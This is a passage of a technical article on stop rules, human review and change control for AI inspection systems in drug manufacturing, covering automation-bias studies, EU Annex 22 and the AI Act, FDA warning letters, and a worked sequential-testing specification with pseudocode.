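FDA's guidance is for traditional chemical tests of drugs and is not legally binding. It does not cover process analytical technology, in which a manufacturer releases product based on measurements made throughout production instead of single laboratory results. It also does not cover tests used only to show whether equipment needs adjusting.

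An AI camera on a production line may fall into either group. If it measures tablets to adjust the pressure of the press, a reading outside the target prompts a correction. The next reading is of different tablets, so a return to normal does not show that those made before the correction are acceptable. The plant has to separate or inspect those earlier tablets.

The number of tests is also very different. Laboratory errors should be relatively rare, and staff can investigate each failure. If a camera inspects 100,000 tablets a day and rejects 1 percent, staff can't investigate all 1,000 rejections. It may be cheaper to discard every rejected tablet without a retest and investigate only when the rejection rate exceeds a fixed limit.

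The US District Court for the District of New Jersey was more lenient towards Barr's microbiological tests, because living organisms make the results much more variable. It let Barr retest and average the results, provided Barr used an outlier test to discredit failing results and did not simply disregard them. A language model's sampled answers can also vary from one attempt to the next. For such a system, the plant should include several readings in the test and decide how to combine them before it begins, because a plan made after the first failure may be designed to overturn it.

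## Handing a case to a person

When the system stops gathering data without reaching a decision, the tablets on the production line or the patient in the clinic still needs one. Before the system goes into use, someone has to decide where such a case waits, who will be told about it and what happens if that person does not answer.

### Safe states and time-outs

A case is in a safe state when waiting does no harm. This is easy to arrange for a finished batch of tablets, because the plant locks the batch in a store and the software blocks its release. On a moving line, a gate can divert a single doubtful tablet into a separate bin. If nobody looks at the batch over the weekend, it will be the same on Monday. The delay costs money, and a very long one could cause a shortage, but the default can be to keep holding.

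A patient may get worse while waiting, so the lack of an answer must never leave them untreated. The eye clinics described earlier refer patients whose images stay unreadable, which is a sensible default because nobody has to make a further decision.

Switching off a running reactor can be the most dangerous option. A reaction that gives off heat still needs cooling, and cells in a bioreactor still need oxygen, whether or not an operator is available. The safe state is usually a slower version of the process, followed by an orderly shutdown if nobody responds.

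| Case | While it waits | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tablet batch | Held in a locked store | Stays on hold, and a deputy gets the alert |
| One doubtful tablet on a moving line | Diverted to a bin | Discarded, and recorded as undecided |
| Patient at an eye screening | No result given | Referred to a specialist |
| Patient in an emergency department | Monitoring and standard care continue | Another clinician takes over at once |
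| Running reactor | Slower feed, full cooling | Orderly shutdown |

The deadline for a person's answer depends on the process. If a reactor will reach its temperature limit in 30 minutes and an orderly shutdown takes 12, the operator has at most 18 minutes to answer, less a safety margin. If people normally need longer than that, the system should go into the safe state first and call someone afterwards. The alert should go to a named person on duty and then to a named deputy, because everyone who shares a mailbox can leave a message for someone else to handle.

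When a reviewer has not finished checking a case, the worst default is to approve it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a simulation in which people reviewed requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond. Participants had ten minutes to check each case against a list of requirements, and the software counted any requirement they had not completed as satisfied. A plant with the same rule would release batches that its reviewers had been too busy to finish checking.

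### What the reviewer needs to see

The reviewer first needs to know why the system stopped, because the reason determines what to do next. If a batch reached its collection limit, the reviewer needs to judge the evidence. If a photograph is out of range, someone may need to check the camera. An out-of-specification result needs an investigation, and the quality unit makes the final decision.

The reviewer also needs every reading, including the discarded ones and the reasons for discarding them, and a list of further data that the plant could still collect. An invented handover for the tablet plant might look like this:

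| Part of the handover | Entry |
|---|---|
| Where the batch is | Locked store, release blocked |
| Why the system stopped | It examined 400 tablets, its limit, without reaching either certainty level |
| Readings | 392 sound and 8 defective, with photographs |
| Discarded readings | 14 photographs, all for blur |
| Further data available | Weighing 50 tablets (one hour) or a laboratory test (one day) |
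| Retests used | None |
| Deadline | The deputy gets the alert at 4 p.m., and the batch stays on hold |

The stop rule uses only the number of defects, but a person can look at the photographs. If six of the eight defective tablets have a chip on the same edge, a tool in the press is probably damaged, and the next step is to inspect the press. The handover includes the number of retests used so that the reviewer does not accidentally order more than the limit allows.

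*Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "human oversight layer". Staff can confirm or override an output on a screen that shows confidence scores and explanations of the model's decision. Only qualified people have access, and the software logs each decision and override. The article is a review and does not test whether such screens lead to better decisions.

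### Whether to show the system's answer

A system that hands over a case usually has a tentative answer, such as "sound, 93 percent". Showing the reviewer this answer could save time, but it could also cause automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

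Wrong suggestions from an AI can greatly reduce a person's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

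Explaining an AI's answer may not help people catch its errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

Real, better-quality advice does less damage. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Their estimates improved on average, but in about 7 percent of cases the expert replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one after bad advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

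The system can instead hide its answer and show only a message that it has deferred. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful.

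| On conditions with a potentially harmful prediction | Correct decisions | Untreated when treatment was needed | Treated when it was not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not" believe so. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though this comparison was exploratory. A reviewer in the tablet plant could similarly read "undecided" as "nothing wrong found".

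This experiment probably exaggerates the case for hiding an AI system's predictions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so about 89 percent of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real system withholds predictions that are uncertain, and many of those are right. Suppose seeing a correct prediction would have raised accuracy to 70 percent. If accuracy was 50 percent with a wrong prediction and 55 percent with none, showing the predictions would be better than withholding them whenever more than a quarter were correct, because 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 50 = 55.

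The plant could have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the system's answer, and send the tablet to a second person if the reviewer and the system disagree. Letting the first reviewer change their answer would be riskier, since the pathologists also gave their own answers first and some still abandoned correct ones. The reason given for the stop must not reveal the system's answer, so "certainty too low" is enough at this stage.

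The review screen can also push people towards one answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. If accepting a tablet takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the plant should expect reviewers to accept too many.

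### Long runs of similar cases

The cases an AI system hands over are not a random sample, and their mix can affect the reviewer's accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of choosing which chest X-rays to hand to a person. The rarer class made up about 3 percent of the training images. When the methods handed over a tenth of all scans, they handed over between 38 and 48 percent of those in the rarer class.

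The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies that a deferral system had handed over. Participants labelled each galaxy "smooth" or "non-smooth" and got no feedback. One group saw equal numbers of each class. In the other two groups, 90 percent of the images belonged to one class.

People did worse on whichever class was common. They classed 72 percent of smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced group but 62 percent when nearly all the galaxies were smooth. After giving the same answer many times in a row, they seemed to doubt that the run could continue and switched to the wrong answer. They did better on the rare class, so average accuracy across the two classes hardly changed, and the overall effect of the mix was not statistically significant. But in the lopsided groups nine galaxies in ten belonged to the common class, so total accuracy was about 65 percent, compared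 with 75 percent in the balanced group.

Studies of airport security and breast screening have found the opposite problem, in which people overlook rare targets. The galaxy sorters were also paid volunteers without special training. A plant therefore can't assume that its reviewers will err in a particular direction. It can mix tablets with known answers into the queue to measure their accuracy and break up long runs. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

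### Twenty hours of review a day

Suppose a plant's camera inspects 20,000 items a day and hands over 3 percent of them to reviewers, who need two minutes for each. Those 600 items take 20 hours to review. If each reviewer can do seven hours of this work a day, three reviewers are just enough.

The estimate is sensitive to difficult cases. If only 5 percent of the 600 items take 20 minutes instead of two, the total rises to 29 hours. It is even more sensitive to the handover rate:

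| Handover rate | Items a day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 600 | 20 | 3 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 33 | 5 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 67 | 10 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 133 | 20 |

If the rate jumps to 10 percent for one day, three reviewers can examine 630 of the 2,000 items, leaving 1,370, or almost 46 hours of work. On normal days they have one spare hour between them, so clearing the backlog would take more than six weeks. A fourth reviewer would cut that to about six days. If the three tried to finish all 2,000 items that day, they would have 38 seconds per item, and the pathology experiment suggests that people rely more on the AI under time pressure. If the system approves unreviewed items by default, the 1,370 would pass without anyone looking at them.

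A surge in handovers also warns that the system may be wrong about items it still decides. A failing lamp makes some photographs doubtful, but it may also cause the system to misjudge others with high certainty. If the lamp caused all 2,000 handovers, a technician could fix it faster than ten reviewers could work through the queue. A high handover rate should therefore halt the whole system and move production to the fallback method.

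The plant can set the limit with a short calculation. At the normal rate, a block of 1,000 items produces 30 handovers on average. If the items are independent and the system halts whenever a block reaches 50 handovers, chance alone will cause a halt in about one block in 2,400, or once every four months at 20 blocks a day. If the rate jumps to 10 percent at the start of a block, the system will halt after about 500 items, with less than two hours of review waiting.

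### The EU's rule on human oversight

The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, incorporates amendments to the Act up to 27 July 2026. Providers must design such systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
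- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state"

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article sets no deadline for a reviewer to answer and no limit on how many cases one person may receive. Its provision on automation bias may do little by itself, since the clinicians who had confirmed that a deferral was neutral still treated too few patients.

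These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, but left Article 14 unchanged. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

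It is doubtful whether the tablet camera would count as high-risk. Under the amended Act, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used solely for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety. A camera that passes the wrong medicine could endanger health. However, to be high-risk under Annex I, it would also have to belong to a product that is covered by the laws listed there and needs an outside assessment.

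### A company that left the question to its AI

On 2 April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, for failing to review AI output. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

The company told inspectors in October 2025 that it used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA cited it for not reviewing these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the rules. The company had also sold its drugs without first validating the manufacturing process. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known validation was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

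Besides the problems with AI, inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. The company has since stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces.

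The company's AI wrote documents and did not inspect products, so the failure did not involve a certainty level or stop rule. But it is relevant to any system that chooses which cases a person sees, because such a system hands over only the cases it recognizes as doubtful. The AI never flagged the missing validation, so someone at the company needed to compare its documents with the regulations.

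## Corrections that change the model

Every case that a reviewer settles becomes a labelled example, and plant managers will be tempted to retrain the model on these examples so that it hands over fewer cases. Taking another photograph affects only the decision about one tablet or batch, but retraining changes the model's parameters and so affects every later decision, including those about tablets that the old model would have classed correctly.

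Retraining can also invalidate the tests that justified the certainty level. Suppose the camera may be wrong on at most 0.2 percent of the tablets it decides without a person, and the plant compares two versions on 10,000 tablets:

| Version | Errors if it decided every tablet | Tablets at or above the certainty level | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 300 (3%) | 7,500 | 10 (0.13%) |
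| Retrained | 200 (2%) | 9,000 | 30 (0.33%) |

The retrained model is more accurate overall, but it exceeds the limit because it assigns high certainty to more tablets, including some that it gets wrong. The plant would have to set a new certainty level and test it on new cases.

*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes a validated state as a claim about continuity. Past test results are evidence about a system's future decisions only if the system stays sufficiently similar. After retraining, those results can't be relied on until someone tests the new version.

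The reviewers' cases are also a poor training set on their own because they leave out the system's confident mistakes. The plant can include some of these by adding tablets from the random checks of accepted product suggested earlier.

### From trigger to rollback

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes updating as a cycle. The manufacturer proposes a new version and locks it, an approval rule judges it on the latest monitoring data, and then a new batch of data arrives. For a tablet plant, the cycle could have seven steps, each with its own stop rule:

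| Step | What the plant does | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Looks for the cause of a drop in performance | End without retraining if the cause is the camera, the lighting or the process |
| Data selection | Labels new tablets and locks some away for the test | Stop at a label budget fixed in advance |
| Retraining | Trains several candidates and chooses one | Stop after a fixed number of candidates, then freeze the chosen one |
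| Test | Runs the frozen version on untouched cases | Stop after the planned number of cases, whatever the result |
| Approval | Compares the results with criteria written before the test | Reject the version if it misses any criterion |
| Release | Runs the new version beside the old one, which still decides | Cancel the release if the two disagree more often than a set limit |
| Rollback | Watches errors and handovers after the change | Restore the old version if either rate crosses a set limit |

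The cause matters because retraining can hide a fault. If a lamp is failing, a model trained on the dim photographs may work well until someone replaces the lamp.

Some faults are visible only when staff look at many cases together. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the client's system for grading manufacturing incidents rated every incident at one site as medium or low risk. The model had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the model gave low grades to incidents that lacked words such as "sterile". The quality team had approved each grade because each looked plausible. The client then required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the system at a site it had not been trained on.

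The trigger for retraining is itself a repeated check. If a plant tests the model's performance every week, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Retraining after every alarm would therefore replace a sound model for no reason. The plant needs a stricter limit for each weekly test or one of the sequential tests described earlier.

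A tested version can go out of date even if no alarm sounds. *Learning how to approve updates* shows that if the data change by at most a fixed amount V per period, on a suitable measure, any version's error risk rises by at most V per period. If a version starts with an error rate of 0.1 percent and V is 0.02 percentage points a month, it will take at least five months to reach the limit of 0.2 percent, so the plant could safely retest it every four months. However, a new coating can change the data by more than any assumed V in a day.

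Approval criteria can also loosen gradually. Suppose a new version passes if its error rate is no more than 0.02 percentage points above the previous version's. Ten updates could then raise the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, although no single increase looks important. Statisticians call this bio-creep, and *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines it for medical software. A fixed limit prevents it by holding every version to the same standard.

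Rollback works only if the old version still suits the product. If the plant retrained the model because of a new coating, the old version may be worse than the faulty new one, and the plant should return to manual inspection. Someone also has to review the batches that the new version has already released, because restoring the old one does nothing about them.

### Testing versions until one passes

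A company that retrains until a version passes makes the same mistake as a laboratory that retests until it gets a pass. Suppose a version must get through 1,500 test cases without an error. A version with an error rate of 0.2 percent, just high enough to be unacceptable, will pass about 5 percent of the time. If developers submit five such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 23 percent, and with ten versions it is 40 percent. Using new test cases for each version does not lower these chances, because they result from the number of attempts.

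Reusing the same test cases can also make a corrected model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the first version makes six errors in 1,500 cases. The developers look at those six tablets, add similar photographs to the training data and test again on the same cases. The second version makes two errors and the third makes none. The third version may have learned little except how to class those six tablets, so its error rate on new tablets could still be about 0.4 percent. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.2 percent, but it no longer applies because the developers used the test cases to build the model.

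Good test data are often too scarce to replace for each new version of a model, particularly in medicine. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) therefore limits what developers learn from each test to whether the version passed. Their possible next versions then form a tree with two branches after every test, and the method limits the probability of approving even one unacceptable version in that tree.

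In the simplest case, the company allows five attempts and stops at the first pass. Before each new attempt, developers can learn from the test only that all earlier versions failed, so the tree has just five versions. Dividing the 5 percent allowance equally gives each test 1 percent. Each version then needs about 2,300 error-free cases instead of 1,500, but all five can use the same 2,300. After a fifth failure, the company should retire the test set. It can use the old cases for training and collect new ones for any later test.

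PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would have companies record which data they used for testing, when and how many times. Staff who have seen the test data should not help train the same model. In small organisations they may do so, but only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data. The draft sets no maximum number of times test data can be used, so the company has to choose one.

Even the first test of a model from an outside supplier may not be independent. As Drapeau points out, a company cannot show that its test cases were not in a huge training set that it did not assemble and cannot inspect.

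### When a model chooses its own training data

In active learning, the model helps to choose its training data. It starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, selects the ones likely to improve it most and sends them to a person or instrument for labelling. It then trains on the labels and selects more examples. *Reduced-order structure-property linkages for stochastic metamaterials* (2025) uses the common method of picking the example with the most uncertain prediction.

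Labelling usually costs money, so the simplest stop rule is a budget. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) includes one in its general description of active learning. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes other rules, which stop when accuracy on a separate validation set barely improves or when the model's predictions stabilise. These rules usually assume that every label costs the same, but in a tablet plant an inspector's opinion may take a minute and a chemical test a day.

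*Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) gives an exact rule for an estimated failure probability. It compares the highest and lowest of the last few estimates and stops when

(highest − lowest) / lowest ≤ ε

If the last three estimates were 2.00, 2.04 and 2.08 percent, the result would be 0.08/2.00, or 4 percent. The process would stop if ε were 5 percent.

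Estimates can change little between rounds even when the model still has more to learn. If the plant adds ten labels a round to a set of 10,000, successive estimates will be close together regardless of the new labels. The estimates can also settle on a wrong value. A model that confidently mistakes one kind of crack for a harmless scratch will never select such cracks for labelling, so its predictions about them can stay stable and wrong. Adding some randomly chosen tablets to each round gives the plant a chance to find these cracks.

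Another approach monitors the examples that the model selects for labelling. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) proposes a stopping rule called ALSBI, which uses a mathematical measure of the examples' smoothness. Examples with low smoothness tend to be informative. The smoothness of the selected examples rises as training proceeds, and ALSBI stops labelling when new examples no longer appear to add useful information.

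Rules that depend on a model's accuracy need labels set aside to measure it. *Geometric Consistency Based Label-Free Validation for Checkpoint Selection in Audio Active Learning* (2026) studies a system that starts without labels, so the validation set must come from the same labelling budget as the training data. If a plant labels 50 tablets in each of 20 rounds, setting aside 200 for validation uses a fifth of the 1,000 labels.

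In that audio system, the stopping method determines which saved version of the model is kept after each round of training, and that version selects the next clips to label. Two stopping methods can therefore lead to different training data. A plant comparing them has to run each one from the start, because replaying the labels from one run would not show which clips the other would have selected.

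The final test should also exclude actively selected examples. They include too many difficult cases, so the error rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate in production. The test should use a separate random sample of the product that the camera will inspect, with extra examples of rare defects counted separately.

### The draft European rules

The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote draft Annex 22 with PIC/S and published it in July 2025. It covers critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Its main provisions for a data-gathering system are:

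- **Types of model.** As mentioned earlier, only frozen, deterministic models should have critical roles. The draft also rules out generative AI and large language models by name.
- **Confidence.** During testing, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable. It should also have a threshold so that it makes predictions only when suitable, with the possible "undecided" result described earlier.
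- **Inputs.** The company should regularly check that inputs still fall within the range for which it intended the model, and define measures of drift.
- **Changes.** After any change to the model, the system or the process, the company must assess whether to retest. It has to justify fully any decision not to.

The draft only recommends considering an undecided flag. Some summaries make this provision sound stronger, such as Drapeau's, which describes thresholds that "force an undecided flag".

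The draft has no provision on systems that decide for themselves to collect another reading, so applying it to them is a matter of interpretation. On a plain reading, the main cases come out as follows:

| System | Frozen | Deterministic | Likely position in a critical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed model requests another photograph or a laboratory test | Yes | Yes | May fit |
| A fixed model samples several varying answers and takes a vote | Yes | No | Excluded |
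| A model retrains itself during use | No | Possibly | Excluded |
| Staff retrain a model offline, test it and release a new frozen version | Yes, between releases | Yes | May fit, under change control |

The first system may fit the rule that identical inputs must produce identical outputs, because a second photograph is a new input and the model can give it a different class. If someone ran the whole series of photographs through the system again, it would have to request the same readings and reach the same decision.

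The rest of the loop could still cause a problem. A tally that starts from zero for each batch is just part of the calculation. But if the system used each finished batch to update its prior probability that the next one is good, or adjusted its own certainty level, an inspector could reasonably say that it was learning during use. The emergency-room system CROS-Mix, described earlier, would have a different problem. It chooses randomly among three stopping policies, so two identical patients could get different outcomes. A version with a single policy would avoid that.

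The draft excludes language models whether or not their outputs vary, so making one deterministic would not lift the exclusion. The draft does not use the word "agent", as Drapeau notes, so how it applies to an AI agent depends on the properties of the agent's parts.

### Exclusion or control by risk

The argument for excluding self-updating models is that they may change after a company tests them, whereas a frozen model stays as tested. Drapeau adds that companies often cannot freeze a model that a supplier hosts, since the supplier may change it without telling them.

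Industry bodies want the rules to depend on risk, not the type of model. In its October comments, ISPE (2025) asked regulators to allow models that adapt or give varying outputs in critical uses, if companies evaluate them rigorously and keep them under control. It also objected to classifying applications only as critical or non-critical, because risk varies by degree. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, from the pharmaceutical federation IFPMA, calls the draft prescriptive and restrictive, but also reports that most current manufacturing applications use locked models. Excluding self-updating models would therefore affect few existing systems.

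The industry has a stronger case for allowing models whose outputs vary than for allowing models that retrain themselves. Medicine makers already control methods that vary, such as potency tests on living cells, and a company can run a fixed language model many times to measure how much its answers vary. A deterministic model can still repeat the same mistake every time. Varying outputs alone are therefore a poor reason to exclude a system. A model that retrains itself is harder to justify because a company cannot test a version that does not exist yet.

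Regulators are reconsidering the exclusion. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), which had no position on the industry's requests in February 2026. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that the drafting group had finished reviewing the comments by April. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters had to decide whether to shift the focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to how it affects quality and patients.

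EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the second was a closed review by the drafting group. In *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how safeguards can stay effective when a model retrains, and how a system should escalate a case when a safeguard detects uncertainty. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions should stay off limits regardless of the safeguards. Academics were invited, but EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists only speakers from industry and professional associations for the six main topics.

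As of 4 November 2026, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for giving the European Commission a final text. EMA wants to update the rules on computerised systems at the same time, and those rules attracted about 2,900 separate comments. Until a final text appears, a frozen model is the safer choice for a plant designing a system now.

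### Approving changes in advance

The United States has a middle way for medical devices, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a plan for future changes before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA originally required manufacturers to lock the whole product before they sold it. For a blood test that uses computer vision, this meant locking the blood collection and the imaging as well as the model.

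In 2019 the FDA proposed a framework for devices that improve with new data. *Surgical Data Science* (2020) summarises the proposal, under which a manufacturer would need a new submission for any modification that significantly affected performance or safety, altered the intended use or made a major change to the algorithm. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves a plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new submission for each.

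For an eye-screening system, a plan might allow retraining on photographs from a second model of camera if the retrained system meets fixed limits on missed disease and unreadable images. Adding glaucoma detection would be a new intended use and would need its own review.

These plans do not cover a tablet camera, which is manufacturing equipment, not a medical device. For AI in drug manufacturing, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 that Drapeau describes as a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for a defined use. The closest European tool is the post-approval change management protocol, which lets a medicine maker agree on a change with regulators in advance. IFPMA suggests these protocols could set performance criteria for self-updating models. But if the final Annex 22 keeps the exclusion, a protocol would probably not be enough to permit a self-updating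 model in a critical use.

Approving changes in advance also leaves the problem of repeated testing unsolved, because a plan that allows monthly retraining could produce 12 versions a year. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts and divide the permitted risk among them.

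## A complete stop specification and how to test it

The tablet plant can put its input checks, defect limits, certainty levels and collection limits into one written specification, then freeze it and test it as a whole. The input check comes first. The specification check comes second, so that a failing result does not lead to another try. The certainty check comes third, and the collection limit comes last because it applies only to cases that are still open.

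| Check | Quantity | Limit | Reason | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Sharpness and exposure | The range covered in testing | Nobody can judge a blurred tablet | Take another photograph | Line operator |
| Input | Strangeness p-value of a sharp photograph | 0.001 | Flags about one normal tablet in 1,000 | Set the tablet aside for a reviewer, without a retake | Inspection team |
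| Specification | Critical defects, such as a wrong imprint | None | One may mean that two products are mixed | Hold the batch and investigate | Quality unit |
| Specification | Probability of an ordinary defect | 0.5 | A later photograph must not overturn a failing one | Count as defective from 0.95, otherwise set aside | Inspection team |
| Certainty | Probability that the tablet is sound | 0.998 | Cost of a review compared with an error | Count as sound, or take another photograph | Quality unit |
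| Certainty | Running score for the batch | 4.55 and −2.99 | Risks of 1 and 5 percent | Accept or reject | Quality unit |
| Collection limit | Photographs per tablet | 4 | More of them add little evidence | Set the tablet aside | Process engineer |
| Collection limit | Tablets per batch | 400 | Leaves about 2 percent of good batches undecided | Hand over the batch | Production manager |

All these numbers are illustrative. The two score limits are Wald's boundaries for defect rates of 1 and 5 percent, and 0.998 comes from a review cost of €20 and an error cost of €10,000. A real plant would have to use its own figures and allow for the camera's mistakes, which the score limits here don't account for.

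### The rule in pseudocode

```
At the start of a batch:
    if this batch number already has a result: call the quality unit, end
    sound = 0, defective = 0, waiting = 0

For each tablet, drawn at random:
    examine it
    if it has a critical defect: hold the batch, call the quality unit, end
    add 1 to sound, defective or waiting
    move any waiting tablets that a reviewer has settled
    if the system has reached a halt limit: hold the batch, halt, end
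    worst = 0.04124 × sound − 1.609 × (defective + waiting)
    best  = 0.04124 × (sound + waiting) − 1.609 × defective
    if worst ≥ 4.554: accept, end
    if best ≤ −2.986: reject, end
    if this was tablet 400: hand over as undecided, end

To examine a tablet, take up to 4 photographs, changing the light after 2:
    blurred or badly exposed     → next photograph
    p-value of 0.001 or less     → waiting
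    likeliest class is critical  → critical defect
    P(defective) ≥ 0.95          → defective
    P(defective) ≥ 0.5           → waiting
    P(sound) ≥ 0.998             → sound
    anything else                → next photograph
    no photographs left          → waiting
```

"Waiting" tablets are those the system has set aside for a reviewer. Because the system does not yet know whether they are defective, it keeps two scores, one counting them all as defective and the other counting them all as sound. It accepts the batch only if the first score is high enough, and rejects it only if the second is low enough. The true score lies between the two, so waiting tablets can delay a decision but cannot raise the risk of a wrong one above its limit, provided the reviewer judges them correctly.

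The system also needs limits that halt it altogether. Each of these would send a technician to the camera and leave the restart to the quality unit:

- A mark appears at the same place in the photographs of two successive tablets.
- Of 100 first photographs, at least 10 fail the quality check. If 2 percent normally fail, chance alone causes this in about one block in 29,000.
- The camera misses at least 7 of 20 test tablets with known defects, which the plant runs through it every day.
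- Of 20 batches, at least three reach the collection limit. With good batches, this happens in about 0.7 percent of such blocks.

### Four batches

**A clean batch.** The first photograph of the 30th tablet is blurred, but the second is sharp and shows a sound tablet. The 64th tablet is still doubtful after four photographs, so the system sets it aside. Without that tablet, the batch would have passed at the 111th. Instead, the system keeps drawing tablets until the reviewer reports, after the 120th, that the doubtful one is sound. The score is now 4.95, and the system accepts the batch.

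In a borderline batch, defects appear at tablets 31, 88, 120, 176, 214, 263, 322 and 371. They are too frequent for the system to accept the batch but too spread out for it to reject the batch. With eight defects, the batch could not pass before tablet 431, which is beyond the 400-tablet limit. After tablet 371, the only possible automatic decision is therefore a rejection, which would take four more defects in the remaining 29 tablets. At tablet 400, the score is 3.29 and the system hands the batch over. A futility rule could have handed it over 29 tablets earlier.

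A speck of dust settles on the lens after the system has photographed 60 good tablets. Every later photograph has a dark spot in the same place, so the model classifies tablets 61 and 62 as defective and the system halts. A technician photographs an empty tray, sees the spot again and cleans the lens. The quality unit has a documented cause for discarding both results, so the system photographs the two tablets again and continues.

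Without the halt, the score would have dropped below −2.99 at the 64th tablet, and the plant would have rejected the batch because of the dust. If the dust had been there from the start, two tablets would have been enough to reject the batch. The system therefore has to halt at the second marked tablet, before it checks the score.

**Two early defects.** The third and seventh tablets are defective. The score falls to −3.01, and the system rejects the batch after seven tablets. An operator may well blame bad luck and want to start again, but the software blocks a second run under the same batch number and alerts the quality unit. If the second defect had come one tablet later, the score would have been −2.97 and sampling would have continued. The plant could specify a minimum sample, such as 20 tablets, so that no batch is rejected after so few. That would not raise the limit on wrong acceptances,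 but the plant would have to set the minimum before seeing any results.

### Behaviour at and between the two defect rates

Simulation is the cheapest way to test the rule. A computer creates thousands of imaginary batches with a known defect rate, runs the rule on each and counts the outcomes. Lewis (1992) tested 26 versions of Wald's test this way in *An Examination of the Performance of a Natural Truncation Point*, with 5,000 simulated batches at each of several defect rates. These included the two rates each version was designed for and others between them.

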